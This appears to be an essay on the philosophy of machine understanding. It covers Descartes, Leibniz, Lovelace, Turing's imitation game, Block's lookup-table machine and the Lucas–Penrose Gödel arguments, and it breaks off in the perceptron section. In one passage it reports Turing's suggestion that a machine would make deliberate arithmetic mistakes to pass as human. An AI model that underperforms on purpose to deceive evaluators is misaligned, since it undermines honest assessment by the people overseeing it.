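# Can machines that recognise patterns understand or think, and how far can their abilities be predicted?

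## The question before computers and the terms it needs

Philosophers were arguing about whether a machine could think some three hundred years before anyone built a general-purpose computer. The argument now centres on neural networks, which are computer systems that pick up patterns from examples, and especially on language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train these models on very large amounts of text. The models write essays and programs, hold conversations and pass professional examinations. Some researchers take this as a sign of understanding, while others attribute it to memorised text and shallow regularities. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces much of the disagreement to unstated assumptions about what meaning, representation and reasoning are.

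People in this debate often treat three questions as one. Does the system understand anything? Can anyone know what it will be able to do before building or running it? Will such systems ever equal human cognition, meaning everything people do with their minds? Answering one of these questions leaves the others open.

A pocket calculator multiplies eight-digit numbers faster than any person, but hardly anyone thinks it understands numbers. Its designers can state in advance everything it will be able to do, although they have never worked out most of the answers it will display. It has no abilities comparable to ours outside arithmetic.

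Chess programs are more complicated. Programmers can be confident that a good one will beat the world champion, but they cannot list its moves beforehand. People can disagree about whether it understands chess even when they can read every instruction. In 1948 the mathematician Alan Turing described a "paper machine", a chess program written in ordinary English for a person to carry out by hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that the person need not know how to play chess, or even that the symbols going in and out have anything to do with it.

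All three questions arise with a chatbot. Nobody wrote rules for its particular skills, its developers cannot reliably foresee all of them, and its range is wide enough for a comparison with human cognition to make sense. The answer to one question may still not settle the others. If the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room argument of 1980 is right, a system might one day match people at every task and understand nothing.

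### Three arguments older than computers

In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes asked how one could tell a machine in human shape from a real person. He accepted that such a machine might utter words, and even words that fit what someone does to it, such as asking what you want when touched in one place and crying out that it is hurt when touched in another. But he thought it could never rearrange its words to answer whatever was said to it, as even the least intelligent person can. He added a test of action. A machine might do many things as well as people or better, but it would fail at others, because it needs a separate arrangement of parts for each task, whereas reason serves in every situation. Both are tests of generality, since a machine with one mechanism per occasion would eventually meet a remark or task it had no mechanism for.

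Descartes predicted that no machine would be able to reply aptly to whatever was said to it. Because this is a claim about behaviour, it could be refuted, and the prediction has failed. Language models converse on virtually any topic and, as Millière and Buckner note, reliably pass short controlled versions of Turing's test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation. Descartes had reasoned that only a being with reason could converse this way, and that machines have no reason. We must now either accept that a machine can have reason or give up apt conversation as the mark of a mind.

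In *Monadology*, an essay he began in 1714 and never published, Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz begins by supposing that there is a machine whose structure makes it think, feel and perceive. He then imagines it enlarged, in the same proportions, until a visitor can walk into it as into a mill. The visitor will find "only parts that work upon one another", and nothing that explains a perception. Leibniz concludes that perception belongs to a simple substance, something without parts, and never to a machine. His argument is about the machine's inner constitution, so it would not be affected by how well the machine talked.

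*Leibniz's Mill Argument Against Mechanical Materialism Revisited* says that the mill adds no premise to Leibniz's argument and only makes vivid what a mechanical explanation has to work with. The argument has two premises. Size, shape and motion cannot explain perception, and whatever properties a body has must follow from its nature. It follows that a body whose nature is purely mechanical does not perceive. The argument depends most on the first premise, and scholars disagree about why Leibniz believed it. Stewart Duncan reads it as an appeal to our failure to conceive how moving parts could add up to a perception. But that failure may be only ours, and Leibniz himself wrote in 1702 that inability to conceive a thing does not prove it impossible.

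Another reading of the mill argument starts from Leibniz's definition of perception as a state that represents many things in one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottfried Leibniz* illustrates this with a mirror. Each part of the mirror represents a different part of a person's body, which gives a collection of small representations but no single view of the whole. Someone looking at that person does have a single view. On this reading, a machine can't have one because, like the mirror, it is made of parts. This is an actual argument, whereas the appeal to conceivability mostly invites agreement, but it requires the further assumption that only something without parts can hold a unified view. It also applies to brains. If a brain were enlarged so that we could walk between its neurons, we would still see nothing that explains a thought. Leibniz accepted this because he placed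 minds in immaterial substances. Anyone who believes that brains think must reject one of his steps, and then cannot use the mill argument against computers alone.

Ada Lovelace wrote about an actual design, Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose calculating machine. Babbage lectured on it in Turin in 1840, and the engineer Luigi Menabrea published an account of the lectures in French in 1842. Lovelace translated the account the next year and added long notes. Nobody built a full-scale engine, as *Lovelace and Babbage and the Creation of the 1843 Notes* records, so her notes became the main description of what it could have done. Punched cards, borrowed from the Jacquard loom, would carry the operations, and the numbers would go in separately. In *Notes by the Translator*, Lovelace thought this separation meant the engine could work on things other than numbers.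 It might compose music, if someone could express the relations between pitched sounds in a form suited to its operations.

She also wanted to prevent exaggerated ideas of what the engine could do. She wrote that it has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". It can follow a mathematical analysis but cannot anticipate any truth. Her claim is about where anything new in the output comes from, though people often read it as the stronger claim that machines cannot surprise us. She stresses in the same notes that a user need not have worked through a formula for the engine to solve it, as long as they know the series of operations. People could even invent arbitrary laws for series and get results they "might not otherwise have thought of obtaining", though she considered this a philosophical amusement. So a person can know the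 whole procedure and still not know the result. Turing relied on this in 1950 when he replied that machines often took him by surprise.

Lovelace thought that only a working engine and experience of its results would satisfy everyone about whether it could follow analysis in its whole extent. Her objection depends on the phrase "know how to order". A person had to set out each operation for the Analytical Engine. The developers of a language model set out a training procedure and supply examples, but nobody sets out the operations the finished model uses to translate a sentence. Even if ordering the training counts as ordering the result, giving the order no longer shows that people knew what they would get.

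### Symbols, meanings and functions

Later versions of these arguments use a few technical terms. *Syntax* is the form of symbols and the rules for handling them, and *semantics* is what the symbols mean. The operator of Turing's paper machine might follow syntax alone, writing "N–QB7" because the instructions call for those marks in that order. A chess player who reads the same marks as a knight's move understands their semantics. A computer program specifies operations on the form of symbols, and much of the dispute is over whether enough of these operations, suitably arranged, could amount to understanding what the symbols mean.

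*Intentionality* is the property of being about something, and has no special connection with intending to do things. A wish for chocolate is about chocolate, and a thought can be about Harry Potter, who does not exist. Words and pictures have content too, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* traces their content to speakers, who use them to convey what is in their own minds. A printed timetable is about trains because people wrote it and read it that way. A sceptic thinks a chatbot's output, like the timetable, is about things only because of its readers and the people who wrote its training text. The opposing view is that some of the system's internal states could be about things in their own right.

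*Functionalism* is the view that what makes something a pain or a belief is the role it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately crude example, in which pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong, a desire for it to stop, anxiety, and wincing or moaning. In humans, a certain kind of nerve activity may fill that role. If something made of silicon fills it in a Martian, the Martian is in pain too. Hilary Putnam's early version of the theory described a mind by a table of rules of the form "if the system is in state S<sub>i</sub> and receives input I<sub>j</sub>, it goes into state S<sub>k</sub> and produces output O<sub>l</sub>".

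If functionalism is true, Leibniz's visitor would not find a perception in any single part of the mill, because a perception would consist in how the parts affect one another. This does not show that functionalism is true. Even if it is, correct answers are not sufficient for a mind, because a mental state would depend partly on its relations to other internal states. Two machines with the same outputs could therefore differ in whether they believe anything.

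### How a language model comes to exist

A neural network consists of layers of simple units with numbered connections. Each unit multiplies its inputs x by the connection strengths, or weights, w, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

output = f(w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>x<sub>n</sub>)

The result goes on to the next layer. Before training, the weights are arbitrary and so is the output. During training, a program computes a number, called the loss, that measures how far the output is from the desired one, then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After millions or billions of repetitions, the network does the task well, using weights that nobody chose individually.

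In a language model the task is to predict text. The text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token given the ones so far:

P(token<sub>i</sub> | token<sub>1</sub>, token<sub>2</sub>, …, token<sub>i−1</sub>)

After "To be or not to", a trained model might give "be" the highest probability. The usual loss for one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and 0.9 gives about 0.11. To generate text, a program repeatedly picks a likely token, appends it, and feeds the longer sequence back into the model.

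Most current models use a design called the transformer, which turns each token into a list of numbers. At every layer, a mechanism called attention updates each list with information from other tokens, weighted by relevance. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can add information from "class" to the numbers for "it".

Developers first train a model to predict the next token across trillions of words. The result, called a base model, continues text plausibly but is not much use for anything else. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions. Developers then turn it into a chatbot through posttraining. They train it on example requests with good responses, then adjust it towards the answers that human judges rank higher. Many now also train models on mathematics and programming problems, rewarding correct solutions.

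Millière and Buckner rightly reject the common inference from this description that a language model only predicts tokens and so cannot reason. They call it the redescription fallacy. People who make it overlook posttraining, which optimises for other things, and mistake the objective that shaped a system for a full account of what the system does. Predicting the next token correctly in a worked calculation may require doing the calculation. The failure of the inference is no evidence that models do reason, and finding out whether they do requires examining trained models.

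### Performance and competence

Psychologists know well that test results can misrepresent ability. *Performance* is what a system does on a test, and *competence* is the underlying ability the test is supposed to reveal. The linguist Noam Chomsky drew this distinction in 1965. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) illustrates it with two students, one who passes by cheating and one who knows the material but fails from anxiety.

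A language model can pass a test without having the ability being tested. The test items, or similar ones, may have been in its training text, or a superficial cue may correlate with the right answers. Either is a likely reason when a model passes a benchmark but fails on trivial rewordings. Models can also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability in question. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a base model that cannot answer in the required format on a false-belief test, which asks what someone with outdated information will think or do. The probabilities it gives to the alternative answers may still show the relevant competence. Comparisons with people can also be unfair when the human participants get instructions and practice trials and the model gets neither. Chaz Firestone argued in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) that a strange, unhuman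 failure may reflect a deep difference in capacity or only a superficial one.

Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers apply the distinction to language models almost exclusively to explain away success. They consider this a bias, the counterpart of the tendency to ascribe human traits too freely. Their complaint seems fair, but it doesn't justify excusing every failure. Anyone who blames a failure on the test's format can check by changing the format and testing again.

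### What "understand" can mean

Competence in what, though? The word "understand" covers at least four things, and evidence for one can be worthless for another.

Sometimes "understand" means *use correctly*. In this sense, a person understands "nevertheless" if they use it properly and respond properly when others use it. The evidence is their behaviour over a wide range of new sentences, which is what Descartes asked for. Current chatbots understand a great deal in this sense.

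Often we want more, namely a grasp of how things depend on one another. Someone who hears from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides can repeat the fact correctly with little idea of how the pull makes the water rise and fall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of car mechanics who understand engines. They can make sense of an engine they have never seen and anticipate how a change in one part will affect the others. In *Beyond explanation*, Finnur Dellsén defines understanding a phenomenon as grasping a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of the dependence relations around it, so understanding comes in degrees. A machine's fluent talk is weak evidence of such understanding, because its training text contains so many good explanations to imitate. Better evidence comes from testing the system on altered and unfamiliar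 cases, and from looking inside it for something that works as such a model.

"Understand" can also require *meaning tied to the world*, so that the word "cabbage" has to connect somehow with cabbages. This connection might matter a lot for cabbages, though it hardly matters for a knight in chess, because the rules settle nearly everything about knights. No number of correct sentences would show whether a system's word has the connection. Deciding that requires knowing how the system acquired the word and what links its internal states to cabbages, as well as a theory of which links are enough. Philosophers disagree about the theory, so two people can accept every fact about a model and still reach different conclusions about whether it understands.

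Finally, *felt comprehension* is the experience of something falling into place. Michaela McSweeney, in *Understanding in Science and Philosophy*, writes of "phenomenal understanding", which a scientist who has lived in a black-and-white room might have on first seeing a red rose. Even in people, the feeling is a poor guide to the grasp of dependence. Henk de Regt argues that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for genuine understanding, and the psychologist Frank Keil found that people often think they know how a helicopter gets its lift when they do not. The difficulty is worse for machines, because a test of skill does not detect the feeling and a chatbot's report of having it is weak evidence, since its training text is full of people reporting the same thing.

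## Turing's test and the objections from stored answers and from Gödel, 1950 to 1996

Alan Turing hoped to discuss thinking machines without first defining thinking. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) opens with the question "Can machines think?" Turing argued that if the answer depended on how people ordinarily use the words, an opinion poll could settle it, which he considered absurd. He instead described a game and asked whether a machine could do well at it.

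### The imitation game

Three people play the original version of Turing's game. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who sends them typed questions and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help, though both can claim to be the woman. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Later in the paper, a man plays alongside the machine, and people now call this version the Turing test.

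Typing hides the players' looks and voices, which Turing considered irrelevant, and the questions can be about almost anything. In his sample exchange, the player declines to write a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, finds a checkmate after fifteen seconds, and takes about thirty seconds to add 34,957 to 70,764. The player answers 105,621, but the correct sum is 105,721. Turing does not comment on the error, but he writes later that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, since perfect accuracy would give it away.

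A machine therefore does well in the game by resembling a person. Turing accepted that a machine might do something that should be called thinking but is very different from what a person does, and so lose the game. He called this a very strong objection, and answered only that it need not trouble us if some machine does play well. Even on his account, failing the game proves little, so the dispute has been about what passing it would prove.

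Turing let only digital computers play the imitation game. He explained that this excludes less than it seems to, because a digital computer with enough storage and speed and the right program can mimic any machine that moves between distinct states according to a fixed table of rules. We can therefore ask whether some program would make a sufficiently large and fast computer play well, without considering every possible design separately.

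Turing believed that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits to play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. That capacity is about 125 megabytes, some 6,000 times that of the Manchester computer of 1950. The standard is fairly low, because a machine can meet it even if interrogators identify it in seven games out of ten, compared with five if they guessed. Ordinary computers had enough memory by 2000, but no program then played this well, and convincing results came only with the language models of the 2020s.

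He also expected that by the end of the century one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". People now say that a chatbot is thinking, but others still disagree.

### Consciousness and originality

The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing replied that, on the most extreme form of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine or another person thinks is to be that machine or person. In daily life, he wrote, we avoid this conclusion by a polite convention that everyone thinks.

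Turing then imagined an oral examination of a machine that has written a sonnet beginning "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick would hardly mind the comparison, the machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Jefferson had dismissed the artificial signalling of feelings as "an easy contrivance". Turing doubted that Jefferson would say this of such answers, and thought the phrase was meant to cover devices like a recording of someone reading a sonnet.

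The reply works against anyone who demands a kind of proof from machines that nobody demands from people. It is less successful at showing that the same conversation is equally good evidence in both cases. We believe that other people have feelings partly because of how they talk, but also because they have bodies and brains like ours, and with a machine we have only the talk. Turing granted that consciousness is mysterious, but thought his question could be answered without solving the mystery. That is reasonable if the question is whether a machine can use words correctly and follow how things depend on one another, but it leaves open whether anything feels to the machine like understanding.

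Lovelace had denied that the Analytical Engine could originate anything. In reply, Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree, who had suggested in 1949 that people might one day build equipment that learns, although the machines of the time did not seem able to. Turing added that Lovelace's evidence gave her no reason to believe in such machines but did not rule them out. The Engine was itself a universal computer, so if any digital machine can learn, the Engine could have mimicked it, given enough storage and speed and a suitable program.

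Others had put the objection differently, claiming that a machine never does anything really new, or never takes us by surprise. Turing asked who can be certain that his own original work did not grow out of what he had been taught. He also said that machines surprised him very often, mostly because he had calculated in a hurry and made mistakes. A critic might attribute the surprise to a creative act in Turing's own mind, but the same would be true when a person or a book surprises us. He thought the critics were assuming that anyone who knows a fact also knows all its consequences, and so undervalued the work of deducing them.

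Surprises of this kind are poor evidence of originality, because any circuit will surprise someone who has misjudged the voltage. The argument from universality is better, because it shows that the machine Lovelace described could run a program that learns. Her description of the Engine does not establish what the machine would then originate.

### A machine that only looks up its answers

Jefferson's easy contrivance is more troubling when it is very large. In 1956 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, pointed out that a machine could in principle pass Turing's test using only an enormous table of replies. The philosopher Ned Block arrived at the same idea and developed it into a detailed argument in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981).

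Block first made the test harder to pass by luck or trickery. Human judges are easy to fool. ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966, imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words, so that "My father is afraid of everybody" would prompt a stock question about the user's father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Judges might also reject an intelligent machine because its style is odd. Block therefore removed the judge and supposed that we can define a "sensible" reply. By intelligence he meant having thought or reason at all. The best behavioural definition he could find was the capacity to produce a sensible sequence of replies to any sequence of remarks. He wrote "capacity" so that the definition would include a paralysed person, or a clever one who pretends to be stupid.

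Block then described a machine that satisfies the definition. There are only finitely many strings of sentences that people can type in an hour. A very large team goes through them all and keeps those in which one party's contributions are sensible throughout. To make the replies convincing, the team might write what his Aunt Bertha would say. The machine stores the strings and works as follows.

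1. The interrogator types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds all the stored strings that begin with A, picks one at random, and types its second sentence, B.
3. The interrogator types C.
4. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B, C, picks one, types its fourth sentence, and continues in this way until the hour is up.

The machine replies sensibly to whatever the interrogator types, yet Block judged that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun and put it in. He concluded that no capacity for sensible behaviour is enough for intelligence, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

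Block's argument still allows that systems built differently from us can think. He imagines meeting Martians who trade with us and write for our journals, but whose minds process information differently from ours, and says it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He claims only that certain processes, such as a simple search through a vast store of answers, do not amount to thought. He also accepts that a machine's intelligence can be its own rather than its makers'. If engineers built a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems, the intelligence it showed would belong to the machine, much as ours belongs to us although our parents helped to produce it.

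Block answers the objection that he has merely changed the meaning of "intelligence", since we ordinarily judge it by what people do. In his example, Jones plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Everyone stops admiring Jones on learning his method, which suggests that inner process matters to the ordinary concept too. Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), accepts that Block's machine lacks intelligence but holds that its linguistic behaviour shows this, rather than its inner process. To defend this view, he needs a difference between the machine's behaviour and a person's that is compatible with Block's stipulation that every reply is sensible.

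### The size of the table

A more obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block considered an estimate that there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them. That makes 10<sup>1500</sup> strings, more than there are particles in the universe.

The computer scientist Hector Levesque, in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), considered a much simpler task in which one can do the arithmetic exactly. A person who cannot add sits in a "Summation Room" and receives a sheet with twenty numbers of ten digits each. A book in the room has ten billion chapters, one for each possible first number. Each chapter has ten billion sections, one for each possible second number, and the divisions continue to a depth of twenty. The person follows the numbers to the right place and copies out the sum printed there.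 This person gives correct answers without adding anything. But the number of entries in the book is

(10<sup>10</sup>)<sup>20</sup> = 10<sup>200</sup>

Levesque allows the universe 10<sup>100</sup> atoms, far more than the usual estimate of about 10<sup>80</sup> for the observable universe. Even then, each atom would have to hold 10<sup>100</sup> entries. A partial table would not help either. If it held 10<sup>20</sup> sums, the chance that it contained the answer for a random list would be one in 10<sup>180</sup>.

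The list can instead be added using a pamphlet that contains a 10 × 10 table of the sums of single digits and instructions to start with the rightmost column, combine its digits one after another using the table, write down the last digit of the result, and carry the rest to the next column. Levesque says that a person who memorises this pamphlet has learned to add, even if they have never heard of addition and don't realise they are doing it. A person who worked through the list with a stored table of the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers would still be adding, in base ten billion. Such a table takes 10<sup>20</sup> entries, which was about the limit of what engineers could build in 2009. But if the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, the same person would be looking up the answer in a single step, not adding.

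Levesque concludes that once a task is too large for a table of stored answers, a system that does it without outside help must take the inputs apart, work on the pieces, and put the results together. For sums, any such procedure counts as addition. He thinks faking an unrestricted conversation in Chinese is even less plausible, because the relation between remarks and suitable replies is far more complex than that between numbers and their sum.

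If intelligence is the capacity for sensible replies, then nothing could have that capacity and lack intelligence, in this universe or any other. A coherent description of one exception therefore refutes the definition, even if there aren't enough atoms to build the exception. Block gave this answer himself. He also noticed that one could repair the definition by requiring the system to reply sensibly without a search that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, but that this concedes his point because it sets a condition on what happens inside the system.

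Levesque's arithmetic makes the test good evidence. Real storage is limited, so when a system answers questions from a range far too large to store, we can infer that it works its answers out. We are then inferring the inner process, which Block said is what matters, from behaviour. The strength of this inference depends on the questions asked. A five-minute chat with an average interrogator covers a small and fairly predictable part of the possible conversations, and Block suggested that a relatively small store of replies plus tricks like ELIZA's might do as well as most people.

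Conversation also allows more methods that fall between a table and understanding than arithmetic does. We know what it takes to add, so we can recognise an unusual method as addition. Nobody has a comparable account of conversation, and Levesque admits that we can currently describe only vaguely what a book for Chinese would contain. Given the numbers, no language model can contain a complete table of conversations, but one could still rely on a mixture of memorised passages and shortcuts that works on most of the questions people happen to ask.

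The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose also thought that stored answers could not get a computer through the test, but he drew a very different conclusion. Penrose (1996), replying to critics, called the approach hopelessly inefficient and predicted that sensitive enough questioning would eventually expose a computer without genuine understanding, at least in most cases. He believed that no computation could supply that understanding, and based this view on an argument from mathematical logic.

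### Gödel's theorem and Lucas's argument

A formal system is a set of starting statements, or axioms, with rules for deriving further statements, all exact enough that a machine could check each step of a proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, shows that a consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove every truth of arithmetic. Feferman (1995) explains in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* that the argument against machines needs only half of the theorem, namely that for any formal system F of this strength there is a statement, G(F), which is true but which F cannot prove, if F is consistent.

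Gödel found a way to code statements and proofs as numbers, so that a statement about numbers can also describe what F proves. He used it to construct a statement, G(F), that is true exactly when F contains no proof of it. If F did contain a proof of G(F), it could also prove that the proof exists, because checking a proof is routine arithmetic. That amounts to proving the negation of G(F), so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it contains no proof of G(F), and G(F) is true.

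This reasoning is elementary enough for F to carry out itself. Writing Con(F) for the statement that F is consistent, F can prove

Con(F) → G(F)

A consistent F therefore cannot prove Con(F), because it could then also prove G(F). This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and most of the problems with the argument about minds come from it.

Turing discussed the mathematical objection in 1950, using a similar result of his own, which showed that any digital computer that answers yes-or-no questions will answer some of them wrongly or never answer them. He replied that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of such limits. He added that people often give wrong answers too, and that finding a question one machine can't answer correctly is a victory over only that machine, since another might answer it correctly.

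The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas was not satisfied. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argues like this:

1. Suppose that some machine is a complete model of the mind. Among other things, it can then produce truths of arithmetic.
2. The machine has a definite stock of initial assumptions and types of operation. We can write these down as the axioms and rules of a formal system F, and whatever the machine can produce as true is a theorem of F.
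3. If F is consistent, the machine cannot produce G(F) as true.
4. A person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G(F) is true.
5. The person can therefore do something that the machine cannot, and the machine is not a complete model of the mind.

An engineer might add G(F) to the machine's axioms. The enlarged machine then corresponds to a new system with a new Gödel statement, which the person can also see is true. The same happens if the engineer builds in a rule for adding Gödel statements without end. Lucas answers Turing that the mechanist claims some particular machine is equivalent to a mind, so he only has to find a fault in whichever machine the mechanist puts forward. He says he is not asking who is cleverer.

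*The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that if Lucas is right, the human mind is not a computer, and nobody can build a computer with all the cognitive abilities of a human being. But this would make little difference to how machines could behave. Lucas allows that people may one day build a machine to simulate any particular piece of mind-like behaviour, and even to do it better than we do. He claims only that no single machine could simulate all of it, and he concedes that the questions machines cannot answer are rather trivial. A machine could pass Turing's test without ever being asked one.

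### Can we know that we are consistent?

The argument's weak point is step 4. Gödel's reasoning shows a person that *if* F is consistent, then G(F) is true, which the machine can also prove. To know that G(F) is true, which the machine cannot prove, the person must also know that F is consistent. But F is supposed to be a complete description of the person's own reasoning, and it might be as complicated as a brain. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, observes that Lucas's argument gives no reason to think we could see that such a system is consistent.

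Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas in conversation that people might be inconsistent machines. Every statement is provable in an inconsistent system, so there would be no unprovable Gödel statement that a person could recognise as true and the machine could not prove. Lucas replied that our inconsistencies are mistakes rather than policies, because we withdraw one side of a contradiction when someone points it out, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert anything. He considered a machine with a rule against stating contradictions, such as rejecting the longer of two conflicting proofs, but dismissed it as arbitrary and irrational. He also held that a mind may assert its own consistency on informal grounds, since Gödel showed only that the consistency of a consistent formal system cannot be proved within that system, and we can reason outside it.

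Lucas fairly distinguishes an occasional slip from a settled inconsistency, but the distinction doesn't give him the knowledge he needs. Resolving to remove contradictions when they turn up doesn't guarantee that none remain, and he admits that the axioms of arithmetic might prove faulty, as those of early set theory did. Appealing to informal grounds doesn't help if F captures everything that a person can come to see as true, because F then also captures the conclusions of the person's informal reasoning. Lucas can reply that F does not capture all this, but he would then be assuming what he set out to prove.

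Lucas also protects his conclusion by how he defines a machine. He says that if a very complex machine answered its Gödel question correctly, it would no longer be a machine, because one could not tell what it would do from its construction and the initial state of its parts, and its builders would have created a mind. This comes close to making it true by definition that no machine has a mind.

### Penrose's versions

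Penrose defended a more careful form of the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concluded from Gödel's theorem that mathematicians do not discover truths by using an algorithm they could know to be sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. Chalmers accepts this, but our reasoning could still follow a sound system whose soundness we cannot establish. Gödel's own conclusion in 1951, as Feferman reports it, was similarly limited: either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or there are problems about whole-number equations that nobody can ever solve.

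Penrose argued that we could recognise any system underlying our mathematics as sound, because it would consist of axioms we can see are true and rules we can see are valid. He thought we could hardly be relying on rules we find dubious. Chalmers replied that the system might be a neural network or a simulation of an entire brain, neither of which divides into axioms and rules. Logicians can construct an axiom system with the same output, but its rules could be as complicated as the network, and nobody could tell by inspecting them whether they were valid.

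Penrose answered that researchers would not need to inspect the finished system, because they would know the procedures that produced it, such as training and simulated evolution, and could construct the formal system from these. But a person can know exactly how a network was trained without knowing whether everything it has learned to assert is true. Penrose also doubted that natural selection could have given us an algorithm for subtle mathematics, which our remote ancestors had no use for. He thought it had favoured a general ability to understand. His only argument that this ability could not itself be computational relies on Gödel's theorem again.

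*Shadows of the Mind* contains another argument, which most critics overlooked and which Chalmers considers much better. It doesn't require anyone to inspect F. In Penrose's restatement of 1996, a mathematician reasons as follows:

1. Suppose that F contains every method of proof available to me, or for short, that I am F.
2. I trust my methods of proof, so on this supposition F is sound. The system F′, which is F together with the assumption "I am F", is then sound as well.
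3. It follows that G(F′) is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove G(F′).
5. But I have just reached G(F′) from the assumption that I am F, which is precisely the kind of reasoning that F′ should contain. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

The argument applies to any F, so if it works, no formal system contains all of a mathematician's methods of proof. Chalmers finds no simple mistake in it. He argues instead, using an idea from the logician Daryl McCullough, that the contradiction comes from step 2 and has nothing to do with computers. Let B(A) mean that a thinker believes A, and suppose that the thinker can recognise its own beliefs and knows that it draws logical consequences from them. By Gödel's method one can construct a sentence G for which the thinker can prove

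G ↔ not B(G)

If the thinker believed G, it would believe both that it believes G and that it does not. It can work this out, so it knows that if its beliefs are consistent, it does not believe G. If it is also certain that its beliefs are consistent, it concludes that it does not believe G. But this conclusion is equivalent to G, so it now believes G, and its beliefs are contradictory. The contradiction arises whether or not the thinker follows a program. Chalmers concludes that Penrose has blamed the wrong assumption, and that we may be sound but cannot know it with complete certainty.

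Penrose replied that a thinker can trust itself without contradiction if it may assert only statements of the form "this computation never stops". He imagines a thinker that asserts exactly the true statements of this form and is privately convinced that it is reliable. Chalmers's sentence G is about the thinker's beliefs. If no program generates those beliefs, G does not have the permitted form, so the thinker never has to assert it and no contradiction arises. A computer program cannot avoid the contradiction this way, because "this program never prints G" is a statement that a certain computation never stops.

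This is a good answer to the charge that confidence in one's own soundness must lead to contradiction, but it does not show that our confidence is justified. A computer program that was certain of its own methods of proof and could examine its own code could follow Penrose's steps and conclude that it was not a program. That conclusion would be false, and the error would lie in the program's initial certainty. The argument would seem as convincing to the program as to a human mathematician, so we need an independent reason to think that our own certainty is better justified than the program's.

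Penrose argues that individual mathematicians make errors but can correct them against an ideal standard, and that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, science would collapse with it. Feferman, a logician who himself finds computational models of the mind extremely implausible, lists several technical errors in Penrose's book but judges that they do not decide the matter by themselves. His work suggests that much less is at stake for science, because all the mathematics with scientific applications appears to fit into a system no harder to justify than elementary arithmetic. The system F in Penrose's argument has to contain every method of proof that people could ever accept, including the most remote parts of set theory. Someone could therefore doubt that all of those methods are sound together and still trust the mathematics that science uses.

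## The first machines that learned patterns and the forecasts made for them, 1957 to 1973

In the late 1950s, researchers began forecasting what computers would be able to do, such as whether one would play good chess in ten years. Gödel's theorem doesn't help with such forecasts, because it is about what a consistent formal system can never prove. Most of these researchers worked on programs that handled symbols by explicit rules. A smaller group built networks that adjusted themselves from examples. The best known was the perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, first described in 1957.

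### How a perceptron learns

In *The Perceptron*, Rosenblatt (1958) described a machine with three stages. Light falls on a grid of sensory points, each either on or off. Random connections run from these points to a set of association units. Some connections excite a unit and others inhibit it, and the unit fires if excitation minus inhibition reaches a fixed threshold. The units that fire send signals to a response unit, which gives the machine's answer. Training changes only the strength of these signals. In the simplest version, every association unit that is active during training becomes stronger, so the same picture tends to produce the same response again.

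Rosenblatt (1961), in *Principles of Neurodynamics*, also studied training that responds to errors. A response unit with two inputs, x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>, is enough to show how this works. It has weights w<sub>1</sub> and w<sub>2</sub> and a threshold θ, and

output = 1 if w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> > θ, and 0 otherwise

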